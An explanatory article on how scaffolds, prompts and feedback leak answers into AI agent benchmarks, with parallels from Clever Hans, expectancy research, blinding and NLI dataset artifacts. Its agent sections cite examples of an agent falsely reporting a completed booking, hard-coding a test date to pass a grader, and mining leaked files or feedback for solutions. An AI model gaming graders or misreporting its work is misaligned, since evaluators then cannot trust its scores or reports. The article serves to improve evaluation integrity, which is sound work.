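# How scaffold and prompt leakage inflate the measured competence of AI agents

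## Agents, scaffolds and the ways an answer can reach a model

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. The software carries out the model's requests, such as opening files, running programs or searching the web, and returns the results to the model. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. They usually publish the result as a single number next to the model's name. Companies and government institutes use these numbers to track progress and decide where they can rely on AI.

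The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, consists of the prompts, tools, files and control code around the model. It can contain knowledge of the tasks in the test. Scaffold leakage occurs when that knowledge reaches the model through the scaffold or the prompt. Readers of the score then credit the model with something that its builders or surroundings supplied.

Sources differ on whether an agent includes its scaffold. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, describes scaffolds as frameworks that coordinate agents, which puts the scaffold outside the agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model and scaffold together, as does *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The wider definition fits agent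 tests better, because nobody can run an agent test on a model without a scaffold.

### One task, from prompt to score

Suppose that a small lending library has a Python program that works out when each loan is due. Books go out for one month, and the program contains this line:

`due = start.replace(month=start.month + 1)`

The line works on most days. For a loan made on 31 January, it passes the date 31 February to Python, and the program crashes. The program also crashes for any loan made in December, because the line passes 13 as the month. A librarian has noticed only the January crash and reported it. The agent's task is to repair the program so that every loan falls due one month later, or on the last day of the next month if that month is too short.

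The scaffold begins by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, the bug report and a description of each tool, such as `open_file`, `edit_file` and `run`. The model can only reply with text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the scaffold executes the call and adds the result to what the model sees next. In this way the model lists the files, opens `loans.py`, runs the program on a January date, sees the error, rewrites the line and tries again. The scaffold may shorten the history when it grows too long, or retry a garbled call. The run ends when the model declares the job finished or reaches a limit on steps. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the same sequence and point out that the scaffold's design determines every step, from the first prompt to the stopping point.

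The grader is the code that scores the attempt. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the state the agent leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The library's grader therefore ignores the agent's closing message and runs five tests that the agent has not seen: a loan on 15 May, one on 31 January in an ordinary year, one on 31 January in a leap year, one on 31 March and one on 31 December. The task succeeds only if all five pass. A repair that only trims the day to the length of the next month passes the first four but fails the December test. The benchmark score is the share of tasks that succeed.

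Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write an agent's benchmark score as $S(m, c, j)$, the reward that model $m$ earns under scaffold $c$ when scorer $j$ grades the work. A leaderboard typically fixes one $c$ and one $j$, and its readers treat the score as a property of $m$. But the choice of $c$ can change the score considerably. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own, according to figures collected by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. This gap does not prove leakage, because a better scaffold can help on any task, but readers cannot tell from the score alone where the competence came from.

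### Eight channels

Anything in the model's input can contain all or part of the answer. The table gives each channel's usual purpose and one line that would leak something about the library task.

| Channel | Ordinary purpose | A leaked line |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | States the job and its rules | "The crash comes from the `replace` call, which also fails in December." |
| Tool description | Tells the model what a tool does and how to call it | "`run` starts the program on a given date, e.g. 2024-12-31, which crashes." |
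| Few-shot example | Shows a worked case in the prompt | "Rental made on 31 December: carry the year first, then trim the day." |
| Retrieved material | Adds passages from a store of documents or earlier runs | "Ticket 118, due dates: solved with `calendar.monthrange` and a carry into the next year." |
| Context file | Gives standing notes on a project, in a file such as AGENTS.md that the scaffold loads into the prompt | "After editing `loans.py`, remember that the tests include a December loan." |
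| Feedback or stopping rule | Reports on the work so far, or ends the run | "Four of five hidden tests pass. Keep going." |
| Files in the environment | Supply the program and whatever it needs to run | `assert due(date(2024, 12, 31)) == date(2025, 1, 31)` |
| The web | Offers documentation and software packages | "Version 1.3: fixed crash for loans made in December." |

According to Guo and colleagues, scaffold builders first worked on the wording of single prompts, including few-shot examples. Builders then began managing everything that enters the prompt over a long run, which brought in retrieval, tool definitions and skill files. Later they added loops that check the work and send back errors. Each addition made agents more useful but also created another way for test knowledge to reach the model.

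Some of the lines in the table look harmless, but whoever wrote the tool description may have copied its example date from the test file. Rules can also leak information. An agent that reads "do not write a special case for 31 December" can infer which case needs attention. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a move towards labelled blocks of rules that contain no hints about the task. Feedback can leak information even when its text is uninformative. If the scaffold sends "continue" only when a hidden test has failed, the agent can infer that its current answer is wrong and keep changing its repair until the messages stop, using the hidden test to find the answer.

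The channels also differ in how easily a reviewer can inspect them. A reviewer can find a leak in the task text, tool descriptions, few-shot examples or a preloaded context file by reading the opening prompt. Retrieved passages, feedback, stray files and web pages often appear only during the run, so the reviewer needs the transcript. Both kinds of leak have occurred in practice. CAISI, for instance, found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, and Anthropic's staff saw Claude gain an advantage from the history of code changes left by earlier attempts.

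None of these channels is illegitimate in itself. A programmer repairing the library's software may read the manual for Python's `calendar` module, and so may an agent. But the programmer cannot read next month's version of the program, in which a colleague has already fixed the fault. CAISI draws the line at information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. By that standard, a context file may warn that the date code is fragile if the project's own developers would have written the warning, but it may not describe the benchmark's hidden tests, which they would not have written about. What is allowed also depends on the kind of task. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests.

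### From a usable interface to the finished answer

A scaffold can give a model anything from a readable display to the solution itself. The most modest help is a usable interface, such as a command that shows a file with line numbers or an error message when an edit leaves code that Python cannot parse. This is ordinary engineering, since a model needs some interface to attempt the task and the same file viewer works equally well for any other program. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its maintainers treat this work as upkeep. They make general fixes and clarify the prompt in their standard scaffold for comparing models, but they do not tune the set-up for higher scores.

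Even an interface can take over too much, though. In the trade-data benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined, the scaffold itself retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models scored 97.5 there, and a script with no language model in it scored 96.8. Nobody had told the models any answers; the scaffold had simply done the work. The condition they draw from this is that the decisions a benchmark claims to measure must be among those the scaffold leaves to the model:

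$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

If the condition fails, the evaluator can either let the model make the decisions or report the score as the performance of the whole system. For example, if the library task is meant to test whether an agent can locate a fault, a scaffold that opens `loans.py` at the faulty line breaks the condition by locating the fault for the model.

The most extreme case is giving the model the answer itself, such as the corrected line of code, which it can copy from the prompt without being able to fix the bug. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early critique of agent benchmarks, notes that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of them, since they tend to hold only a few hundred items and a developer can program knowledge of those items directly into the agent. Such a table would be useless on a new bug, so its score would not be a measure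 of skill.

People disagree about scaffolds that help an agent without giving it the full solution. A scaffold can supply general method, such as "reproduce the crash before you change anything". It can supply knowledge of the field, such as "month arithmetic tends to fail at month ends, in leap years and at the turn of the year". It can also supply knowledge of the specific test, such as "one of the tests uses 31 December". With that last hint, the agent must still write the repair, but it can no longer overlook December, and that risk is most of what makes the task hard.

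People disagree partly because they use the score for different purposes. The maintainers of SWE-bench accept elaborate scaffolds, with document retrieval or several attempts and a review step, as valid ways of solving GitHub issues. They also run a separate leaderboard with one minimal scaffold for comparing models. A scaffold that supplies information about calendars is useful to a library buying a repair service, but it prevents a researcher from measuring the model's own knowledge of calendars.

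Whether advice in a prompt is a shortcut also depends on how much the benchmark claims to cover. *AI Agents That Matter* sorts benchmarks into four levels of generality: one fixed distribution of problems, one task under changing conditions, any task in a domain, and agents in general. Advice about month ends is fair preparation for a benchmark that claims to cover only date bugs, but it is a shortcut in one that claims to cover software repair and happens to contain many date bugs. *AI Agents That Matter* proposes holding back test material that differs more from the visible material the broader the claim is. Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks in its survey had a suitable held-back set or a stated plan to make one.

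The hardest cases depend on how a piece of advice got into the scaffold. A builder might watch the agent fail the December test and then add the sentence about the turn of the year. The sentence is true and could appear in any textbook, but the builder would have picked it from hundreds of equally true sentences because of this one test. Wording alone won't reveal this, but comparing the sentence's effect on old and new tasks can. General help works equally well on new tasks of the same kind, so if the sentence raises the score much more on the old items than on newly written date bugs, the difference is leakage.

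Following the NAAIMES guide would have stopped the builder earlier. The guide tells evaluators to adjust prompts only on items that are separate from those used for the final score, and lists failing to do so among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, then 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final measurement. The guide covers automated tests in general and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

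### Related faults, and the matter of intent

Scaffold leakage is easy to confuse with other ways a score can mislead. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has named two of them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define solution contamination as a model's access to information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. They define grader gaming as exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring to score highly without doing what the task was meant to require. In the library example, solution contamination occurs when an agent downloads the repaired program from the web. An agent that adds "if the date is 31 December 2024, return 31 January 2025" is gaming the grader, because the test passes but every other December loan still crashes.

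CAISI distinguishes both from training contamination, in which the test items were already in the model's training data. A model may have read the repaired loan program during training and reproduce it from memory, even if the prompt contains no hints. Solution contamination can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Training contamination stays with the model in any scaffold, whereas a hint in a context file helps every model tested with that file. The faults can also combine. The agent whose code had a special case for 31 December 2024 needed to know the date in the hidden test, and a leaky scaffold could have supplied it.

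Hamin and Edelman categorize and measure what an agent does during a run. In CAISI's logs, solution contamination accounted for successes in at least 0.3% of runs on one set of hacking challenges and 0.1% on a coding benchmark, while grader gaming reached 4.8% on another set of security tasks. These figures don't measure how often builders put test knowledge into the scaffold beforehand. The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, counts it as cheating when a submitter "provides task-specific information to their agent". It treats loopholes that the agent finds itself as a separate matter.

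Often no one is to blame for an inflated score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches the goal by a shortcut. It adds that the label need not imply deceptive intent. An agent that reads "also fails in December" in its task text has not cheated by this definition, because it broke no rule and stayed within its scope, but its score is still inflated.

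CAISI's approach handles such cases better because it focuses on whether the measurement is valid. According to NIST's *Background* to the CAISI findings, validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or meant. By the same reasoning, a leaked answer can undermine the measurement even if the person who leaked it acted in good faith, as the engineer who forgot to delete a configuration file and the builder who added one helpful sentence about December may have. Similarly, the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse reputed to do arithmetic, gave away the answers through small movements they did not know they were making.

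## Handler cues and blinding in later research

Clever Hans gave his answers by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse stopped tapping when he saw a slight movement that his questioners unknowingly made at the right number. Pfungst had studied only one horse and a few people. His experiments could not show how often researchers unknowingly cue their subjects in ordinary research, where they know which result they hope for and seldom suspect that they are helping to produce it. Psychologists returned to the problem half a century later, in experiments with people and then with laboratory rats.

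### Bright rats and dull rats

In the early 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 psychology students at the University of North Dakota five rats each and asked them to teach the animals to run a maze. The rats were all of the same strain, but Rosenthal and Fode told half of the students that their rats came from a line that was good at mazes, and the other half that theirs came from a dull line. The maze was T-shaped, and the rats had to learn that the food was in the darker arm. Over five days the "bright" rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day and the "dull" ones about 1.5. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point 29% of the time, compared with 11% for the "bright" ones.

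*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports that students with "bright" rats afterwards described their animals as more pleasant and likeable. They also said they had been friendlier and more enthusiastic with them, had talked less, and had handled them more often and more gently. The expectation therefore probably worked through several days of different treatment. Unlike Clever Hans, who could not do arithmetic at all, the "bright" rats really did run the maze better by the end. It would have been a mistake, however, to attribute the difference to breeding. A comparison of two AI models can go wrong in the same way if engineers tune the prompts more patiently for the model they expect to win.

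Rosenthal and Reed Lawson found a similar difference at Ohio State University with rats in Skinner boxes, chambers where an animal presses a lever for food. Rosenthal and Jacobson then tried the method in an elementary school in South San Francisco. They picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers that these children were likely to make rapid gains, based on a test. The chosen children later gained more than the rest on intelligence tests, mainly in the first and second grades. Rosenthal and Jacobson conjectured that the teachers had conveyed their expectations through tone of voice, facial expression, touch and posture. Stephen Raudenbush and Anthony Bryk analysed 18 repetitions of the school experiment and found a weaker effect where teachers already knew the children.

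The rat experiment involved 60 rats but only 12 students, and its sample size was effectively 12 because each student's behavior could affect all the rats in their care. The students also recorded their own animals' runs, so recording errors could explain some of the gap, although Rosenthal saw no sign that anyone had falsified results. Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 expectancy studies in 1968 and argued that most had not clearly shown an effect. They thought misrecording or deliberate help could often explain the remaining effects just as well as unconscious signals could.

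In another of Rosenthal and Fode's experiments, student experimenters asked people to judge from photographs how successful strangers were, and obtained higher ratings when they expected them. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups repeat the experiment with different information about the expected result, and found no sign that the information affected the ratings.

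Later research suggests that expectancy effects are real but vary widely in size. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin pooled 345 studies and found an average effect of 1.73 standard deviations in studies of animal learning, but only 0.17 in studies of reaction time. The median was 0.82 in published articles and similar sources but 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when they find little effect. In studies with specific checks against cheating and recording errors, the median was 0.48. Selective publication and recording errors therefore probably account for much of the reported effect, but not all of it.

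### Detection dogs and their handlers

A police dog's alert can lead to a search, so it matters outside the laboratory whether the dog or the handler produced it. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, recruited 18 handlers with dogs trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team completed two rounds of four short searches. The search areas contained no drugs or explosives, so every alert was an error.

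The four searches differed in what might mislead the team. In one, the researchers put up a piece of paper and told the handler that it marked the location of a scent. In another, they hid sausage and tennis balls as decoys for the dog. A third search had the paper and the decoys in the same place, and the fourth had neither.

Handlers reported 225 alerts over 144 searches. The average number of alerts was the same in all four conditions, but their locations differed. Where there was a paper marker, alerts clustered around it more than around the sausage and tennis balls. Searches without an alert were also more common where there was no paper. The handlers' beliefs therefore influenced the location of alerts more than the scents did.

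Lit and colleagues counted the alerts that handlers reported, so their results do not show that the handlers cued their dogs. A dog signals a find with a trained behaviour, such as sitting down, and the handler then announces it. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* separates two possible errors. The handler may call an alert that the dog never gave, or may unintentionally prompt the dog to give one. The counts do not distinguish between these errors, and only the second could be a Clever Hans effect in the strict sense.

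The lack of target scents also limits the result, because we can't tell whether these dogs would have responded more strongly to explosives than to a piece of paper. The search with neither paper nor decoy was a weak control, since the handlers expected to find something there too. To measure how much the handlers' belief contributed to the total of 225, the researchers would have needed some handlers who believed the room was empty. Anyone assessing what a dog can do needs to know whether its handler prompted it or misread it, though the distinction may matter little to a court, because the search goes ahead either way.

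Cues can also come from the samples. *Working Dogs*, an editorial on detection-dog research, recounts how Guest and colleagues investigated a sudden drop in the performance of their medical detection dogs, which were meant to recognise disease from the smell of urine. The presence or absence of a dipstick, the paper strip used in urine tests, had helped the dogs tell the training samples apart. Blinding the handler would not have exposed this cue, because it did not come from the handler.

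### Dogs that ignored their owners

In a standard test of dogs' social skills, an experimenter points to one of two containers and lowers her arm. The owner then releases the dog to look for food. Dogs do better at this than chimpanzees, and some researchers have built theories of domestication on the result. But the owner usually sits right behind the dog, holding it, and can see where the experimenter points. If owners steer their dogs, the theories lose much of their support.

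Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012), in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, tested whether owners influence their dogs' choices, using 69 pet dogs with 20 trials each. They told every owner not to help, but gave the owners different beliefs about where the food was. Both pots held food in every trial. The experimenter talked while the dog ate so that the owner would not notice it eating from a pot the owner thought was empty.

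| What the owner knew or believed | Did the experimenter point? | Dogs' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: blindfold and earphones (17 dogs) | Yes | Followed the gesture above chance |
| Food is in the pot she points to (18 dogs) | Yes | Followed the gesture above chance |
| Food is in the other pot (17 dogs) | Yes | Followed the gesture above chance |
| Food is in the pot she named to the owner (17 dogs) | No | Chose at random |

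The owners' beliefs made no detectable difference. Dogs with blindfolded owners did about as well as dogs whose owners expected them to follow the gesture (p = 0.960) and dogs whose owners expected them to go the other way (p = 0.665). The deception had worked, since owners who believed that the gesture marked the empty pot later rated their dogs as less successful than they were by the experimenter's count.

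In a second experiment, with 31 other dogs, the researchers let the owners point, command and push as much as they liked from the chair. When the experimenter made no gesture, 10 of 16 dogs reliably went where their owner sent them, but only 2 of 15 did when the experimenter had just pointed to the opposite pot. *Owners fail to influence the choices of dogs in a two-choice, visual pointing task* (Hegedüs, Bálint, Miklósi and Pongrácz, 2013) reported a similar negative result a few months later.

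These are good reasons to think that dogs can follow a pointing finger without help from their owners, but weaker evidence that owners give no usable cues. Each group had only 17 or 18 dogs, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The dogs also got to eat from whichever pot they chose, so they had little to gain by studying their owners, even though the experimenter praised some choices and called others wrong. Clever Hans, by contrast, was rewarded with carrots and bread for correct answers for years. Schmidjell and colleagues add that the experimenter knew the purpose of the study and could have influenced the dogs, and that a more complicated task might give a different result.

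Still, the studies are a useful corrective. An informed person in the room or a hint in the prompt can provide a cue, but only a test can show whether the subject used it.

### Whose knowledge is on the page

The clearest test of that kind came out of a dispute over facilitated communication, in which a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. The method began in Australia in the 1970s and spread through the United States around 1990. Clients whom doctors had considered profoundly disabled appeared to write fluent sentences. Some of the messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and courts had to decide who had written them. Most facilitators believed they were only steadying a hand, so their own accounts could not settle the question.

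In the test, the client and facilitator each look at a picture that the other cannot see, and the client then names their picture by typing with the facilitator's usual support. On some trials both see the same picture, such as a key. On others the client sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, and neither knows that the pictures differ. The typed word on these trials will be "key" if the client is the author and "cup" if the facilitator is.

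Douglas Wheeler and colleagues ran such a test with 12 clients and nine facilitators at a residential centre in New York State and published the results in 1993. No client typed the correct name of a picture that only the client had seen. When the client and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture. Other teams got similar results, and in 1994 the American Psychological Association adopted a resolution stating that the method had no scientifically demonstrated support.

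Defenders of the method replied that formal testing makes clients anxious, and that a client may know a word but be unable to retrieve it on demand. Those explanations could account for a blank page or a string of random letters, but not for the answer "cup" from a client who had seen only a key and had no way of knowing about the cup. They also don't explain why the same clients could name pictures in the same setting when the facilitator also saw the pictures.

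A conflicting-cue test, in which the cue points to a wrong answer, is stronger than a test that removes the cue. If performance falls when the cue is removed, the reason is open to dispute. If the subject follows the cue to a specific wrong answer, it is clear where the answer came from. Schmidjell and colleagues used the same logic with the owners who believed that the food was in the other pot. The dogs followed the gesture, and the owners' belief had no detectable effect.

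### Who must not know what

Blinding means keeping information from someone in a study so that it cannot affect the result. One of its first systematic uses was in 1784, when Louis XVI appointed a commission to investigate mesmerism. Franz Mesmer and his followers claimed to heal people by directing an invisible fluid, "animal magnetism". The commissioners, among them Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, had Mesmer's follower Charles Deslon magnetise one tree in Franklin's garden at Passy. They led a blindfolded boy of 12 from tree to tree, and he collapsed at one Deslon had not magnetised. Other subjects felt nothing when a magnetiser worked on them without their knowledge, but had fits when they wrongly believed he was at work. The commissioners concluded that imagination produced the effects.

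The commission blinded the subjects, and later researchers extended blinding to everyone else who can affect a result. In a trial of a painkiller, patients who know that they received the drug may report less pain because they expect to feel less. A nurse who knows may encourage them more or give them extra care. An assessor judging whether a patient's walk has improved may lean towards "yes" in doubtful cases, and an analyst may find plausible reasons to exclude patients whose data weaken the expected result. The term *double-blind* does not specify which of these people were unaware of the group assignments. *Reporting animal research*, which explains the widely used ARRIVE guidelines, therefore asks authors to state who knew the assignments at each of four stages: allocation, the conduct of the experiment, outcome assessment and data analysis.

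In agent tests, code often replaces the human assessor. The person who builds the scaffold is the nearest equivalent of the handler, and automatic grading does not blind that person.

Concealed allocation prevents bias in how patients are enrolled. A doctor who knows that the next patient will receive the placebo may hold back someone who seems especially ill and enrol a healthier patient instead. The groups then differ from the start, even if everyone is blind afterwards. To prevent this, trials keep each assignment at a central office or in a sealed envelope until the patient has joined. This is possible even in a trial of surgery, where the surgeon must later learn the assignment. Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials in 1995 and found that inadequate concealment was associated with odds ratios exaggerated by 41%, and a lack of double-blinding with odds ratios exaggerated by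 17%.

A placebo makes it possible to blind the patient. It looks and tastes like the real treatment and takes as long, but lacks the ingredient under test. It therefore also controls for everything else that comes with treatment, such as attention, ritual and hope. If the real drug tastes bitter and the placebo does not, patients can guess their group and the blinding fails.

Blinding a study of behaviour often takes little effort. *EthoCRED*, a framework for judging research on how pollutants affect animal behaviour, suggests putting codes on animals, containers, test arenas and video recordings, so that the person scoring a video cannot tell which fish were exposed to the chemical. It does not treat an unblinded study as automatically unreliable, since some treatments are plainly visible to the observer. According to *Reporting animal research*, at least some stages of an experiment can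 always be blinded.

Many papers do not report what precautions their authors took. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, examined 346 experimental studies from two leading psychology journals and found that most did not reveal whether an experimenter had been in the room. One reason may be that computers now give the instructions and record the answers, which makes experimenter bias seem like a thing of the past. Rosenthal foresaw this automation in the 1960s but did not think it would solve the problem. In a passage that Klein and colleagues quote, he pointed out that experimenters or their colleagues "must program the computer and thereby influence the output". He did expect automation to remove unplanned differences in how an experimenter treats different groups, which he considered important. A scaffold is a program of this kind, and it can give every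 model the same hint while treating them all identically.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists have no patients to blind, but they do have expectations. A team that measures a known constant may search hard for errors while its result disagrees with the accepted value and stop searching once the two agree. The published value then drifts towards the old one. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the team has fixed its methods. The simplest form adds a secret number to the measurement:

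$$x_{\text{shown}} = x_{\text{true}} + \delta$$

The analysts see only $x_{\text{shown}}$. They can still calculate the statistical uncertainty and see how far the result moves when they change a correction, because $\delta$ cancels out when they subtract one version from another. But they cannot see whether a change brings the result closer to the value they expect. Once they have agreed on every step, they learn $\delta$, subtract it and publish the result, whatever it is.

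The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon, built the offset into its equipment. Two physicists from outside the team set the experiment's main clock slightly off its nominal frequency and kept the exact value secret in an envelope. Without that value, nobody on the team could convert the data into a final answer. The team opened the envelope in February 2021, after finishing the analysis of its first data. In searches for rare particles, analysts usually hide the region of the data where the signal would appear. They develop their selection rules on the remaining data and then open the hidden region once.

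Blind analysis prevents researchers from adjusting their analysis until the number looks right. The result can still be wrong because of an equipment error or a bad method that everyone agreed on beforehand.

### How much bias blinding removes

Estimates of how much a lack of blinding inflates results vary widely, partly because researchers have compared different things. The most common approach is to compare the effects reported by studies with and without blinding. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) did this in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, using text mining and a literature review. They found that blind methods were uncommon and that non-blind studies tended to report larger effects and more significant p-values. *Reporting animal research* puts the inflation at up to 30 to 45% where measures such as randomisation and blinding are missing, but this figure does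 not isolate the effect of blinding, and the guideline describes direct evidence from animal research as limited.

*Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* used a larger sample, drawn from 19 meta-analyses of oral health treatments with 224 trials and 106,716 patients. Trials that did not blind both patients and assessors reported effects 0.19 larger (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32). An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual rule of thumb, but many useful treatments have effects no larger than that.

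All these comparisons share a weakness. Researchers who skip blinding may also be careless about allocation, sample size or missing data, so the difference between the two sets of studies need not come from blinding. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for trials in which a blinded and a non-blinded assessor had judged the same outcome in the same patients. Everything else was then equal. For yes-or-no outcomes they found 21 such trials in 2012 and calculated the ratio

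$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{non-blind}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{blind}}}$$

where OR is the odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it. An ROR below 1 means that the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew who had received it. The average was 0.64. If blind assessors had arrived at an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, the non-blind assessors would have arrived at about 0.51 and reported that the treatment nearly halved the odds. In a companion review of 24 trials with outcomes on a measurement scale, published in 2013, non-blind assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% on average.

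In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, published the MetaBLIND study in the *BMJ*. It covered 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and unexpectedly found no average difference between trials with and without blinding, whether of patients, treatment providers or assessors. For patient-reported outcomes, where one would expect the most bias, the ROR was 0.91, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues call the overall evidence inconsistent in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023).

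MetaBLIND is hard to dismiss, but it is also hard to take as proof that blinding makes no difference. The interval from 0.61 to 1.34 is compatible with a lack of blinding greatly exaggerating effects, leaving them unchanged, or understating them. The study also returned to comparing different trials, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. Moustgaard and colleagues suggested that blinding might matter less than people think or that their method might have missed its effect, and they advised researchers to keep using it in the meantime.

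Hróbjartsson's earlier reviews have the opposite limitation. Few trials use two sets of assessors unless the outcome is open to judgement, so those that do probably show the bias near its worst. That would fit what is known about observer error. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on how social insects recognise members of their own colony, lists vague definitions, subjects that are hard to see and subjective judgements among the conditions that invite bias. It also cites psychological studies in which two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. An average over all of medicine includes many outcomes, such as death, that an assessor's hopes can do little to distort.

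So no single figure describes the effect of blinding. Nearly all of these numbers also concern patients and assessors, so they are little help in estimating the effect of a handler who can pass on the answer. That effect depends on how much the handler knows and how well the subject can use that knowledge. In facilitated communication, it accounted for all of the apparent ability.

### When the trainer is part of the ability

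Some animal researchers object that strict controls can destroy the skills they are supposed to measure. Irene Pepperberg taught the grey parrot Alex to name objects by letting him watch two people talk about an object and compete for it. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe among people who used signs from American Sign Language with her throughout the day. These researchers argue that such skills develop in exchanges with familiar partners. On this view, an animal alone with a machine has little reason to display them, so its failure would reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of skill.

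Research on detection dogs gives the objection some support. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs searched with two different handlers. They found a larger share of the targets with the first handler, and three of them would not work for the second at all. With the second handler, the dogs were more often distracted and carried their tails low. One handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a gun fires the same way whoever holds it, but a dog needs an emotional connection before it will give its full effort.

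Blindfolding a handler to prevent cues may itself affect the dog's performance. In the pointing experiment by Schmidjell and colleagues, the dogs with blindfolded owners were the only group whose performance fell significantly between the first ten trials and the last ten. The researchers thought that these owners had probably encouraged their dogs less, because they could not tell when the dogs had done well, or that the owners' odd behaviour had unsettled the dogs. They called both explanations speculative.

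However, a drop of this kind is ambiguous, because the familiar handler may have supplied motivation, cues, or both, and replacing the handler with a stranger removes both. Keeping the trainer present but unaware of the correct answer separates the two. Pepperberg and the Gardners did this themselves. In Pepperberg's tests, one person showed Alex an object while the main trainer sat with her back to him and repeated aloud the word she heard, without knowing what he was looking at. The Gardners projected slides that Washoe could see but the person reading her signs could not. With people still present, both animals named most of the objects correctly.

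Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer used a different arrangement in 2004 for Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of some 200 toys and other objects. The owner had to know the answer in order to say the name, so the researchers made sure he could not give Rico any cue beyond the name. They laid out ten objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another. The owner asked for an object by name, and Rico went next door alone to choose, where he could see neither his owner nor the experimenter. He brought back the right object 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected from guessing.

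## Cues in machine-learning tests before agents

A computer program taking a written test has no handler to watch, but the test material can contain cues, as the dipsticks did for the medical detection dogs. In the late 2010s, researchers found such cues in several well-known machine-learning tests. In most of these tests, the model was not an agent. It received one question and returned one answer, which made the cues easier to isolate.

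### Half of the question

In a test of natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Answering correctly should require the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, which looks only at single words and pairs of words, on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, it gave the right label 67.0% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

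In this method, called a partial-input baseline, the researcher removes a part of the question that should be necessary, trains and tests a model on the rest, and compares the score with chance. A score well above chance means the rest contains cues. The trade-data script that scored 96.8 on an agent test used much the same idea, but left out the language model instead of part of the question.

The cues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they found quick ways to do so. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose that the premise did not mention. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the workers' instructions, which contained a single worked example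 about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset.

To see whether better models relied on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues called the items that their classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard". The best of three leading models, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, but the model still answered most of the hard items correctly. The classifier got all of those items wrong by definition, so the better model must have used the premise or subtler cues in the hypothesis. A partial-input baseline can show that a model could pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, but it can't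 show how a particular model passed.

Some other inference datasets had the same problem as SNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Such cues are also hard to remove once a dataset is built. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels.

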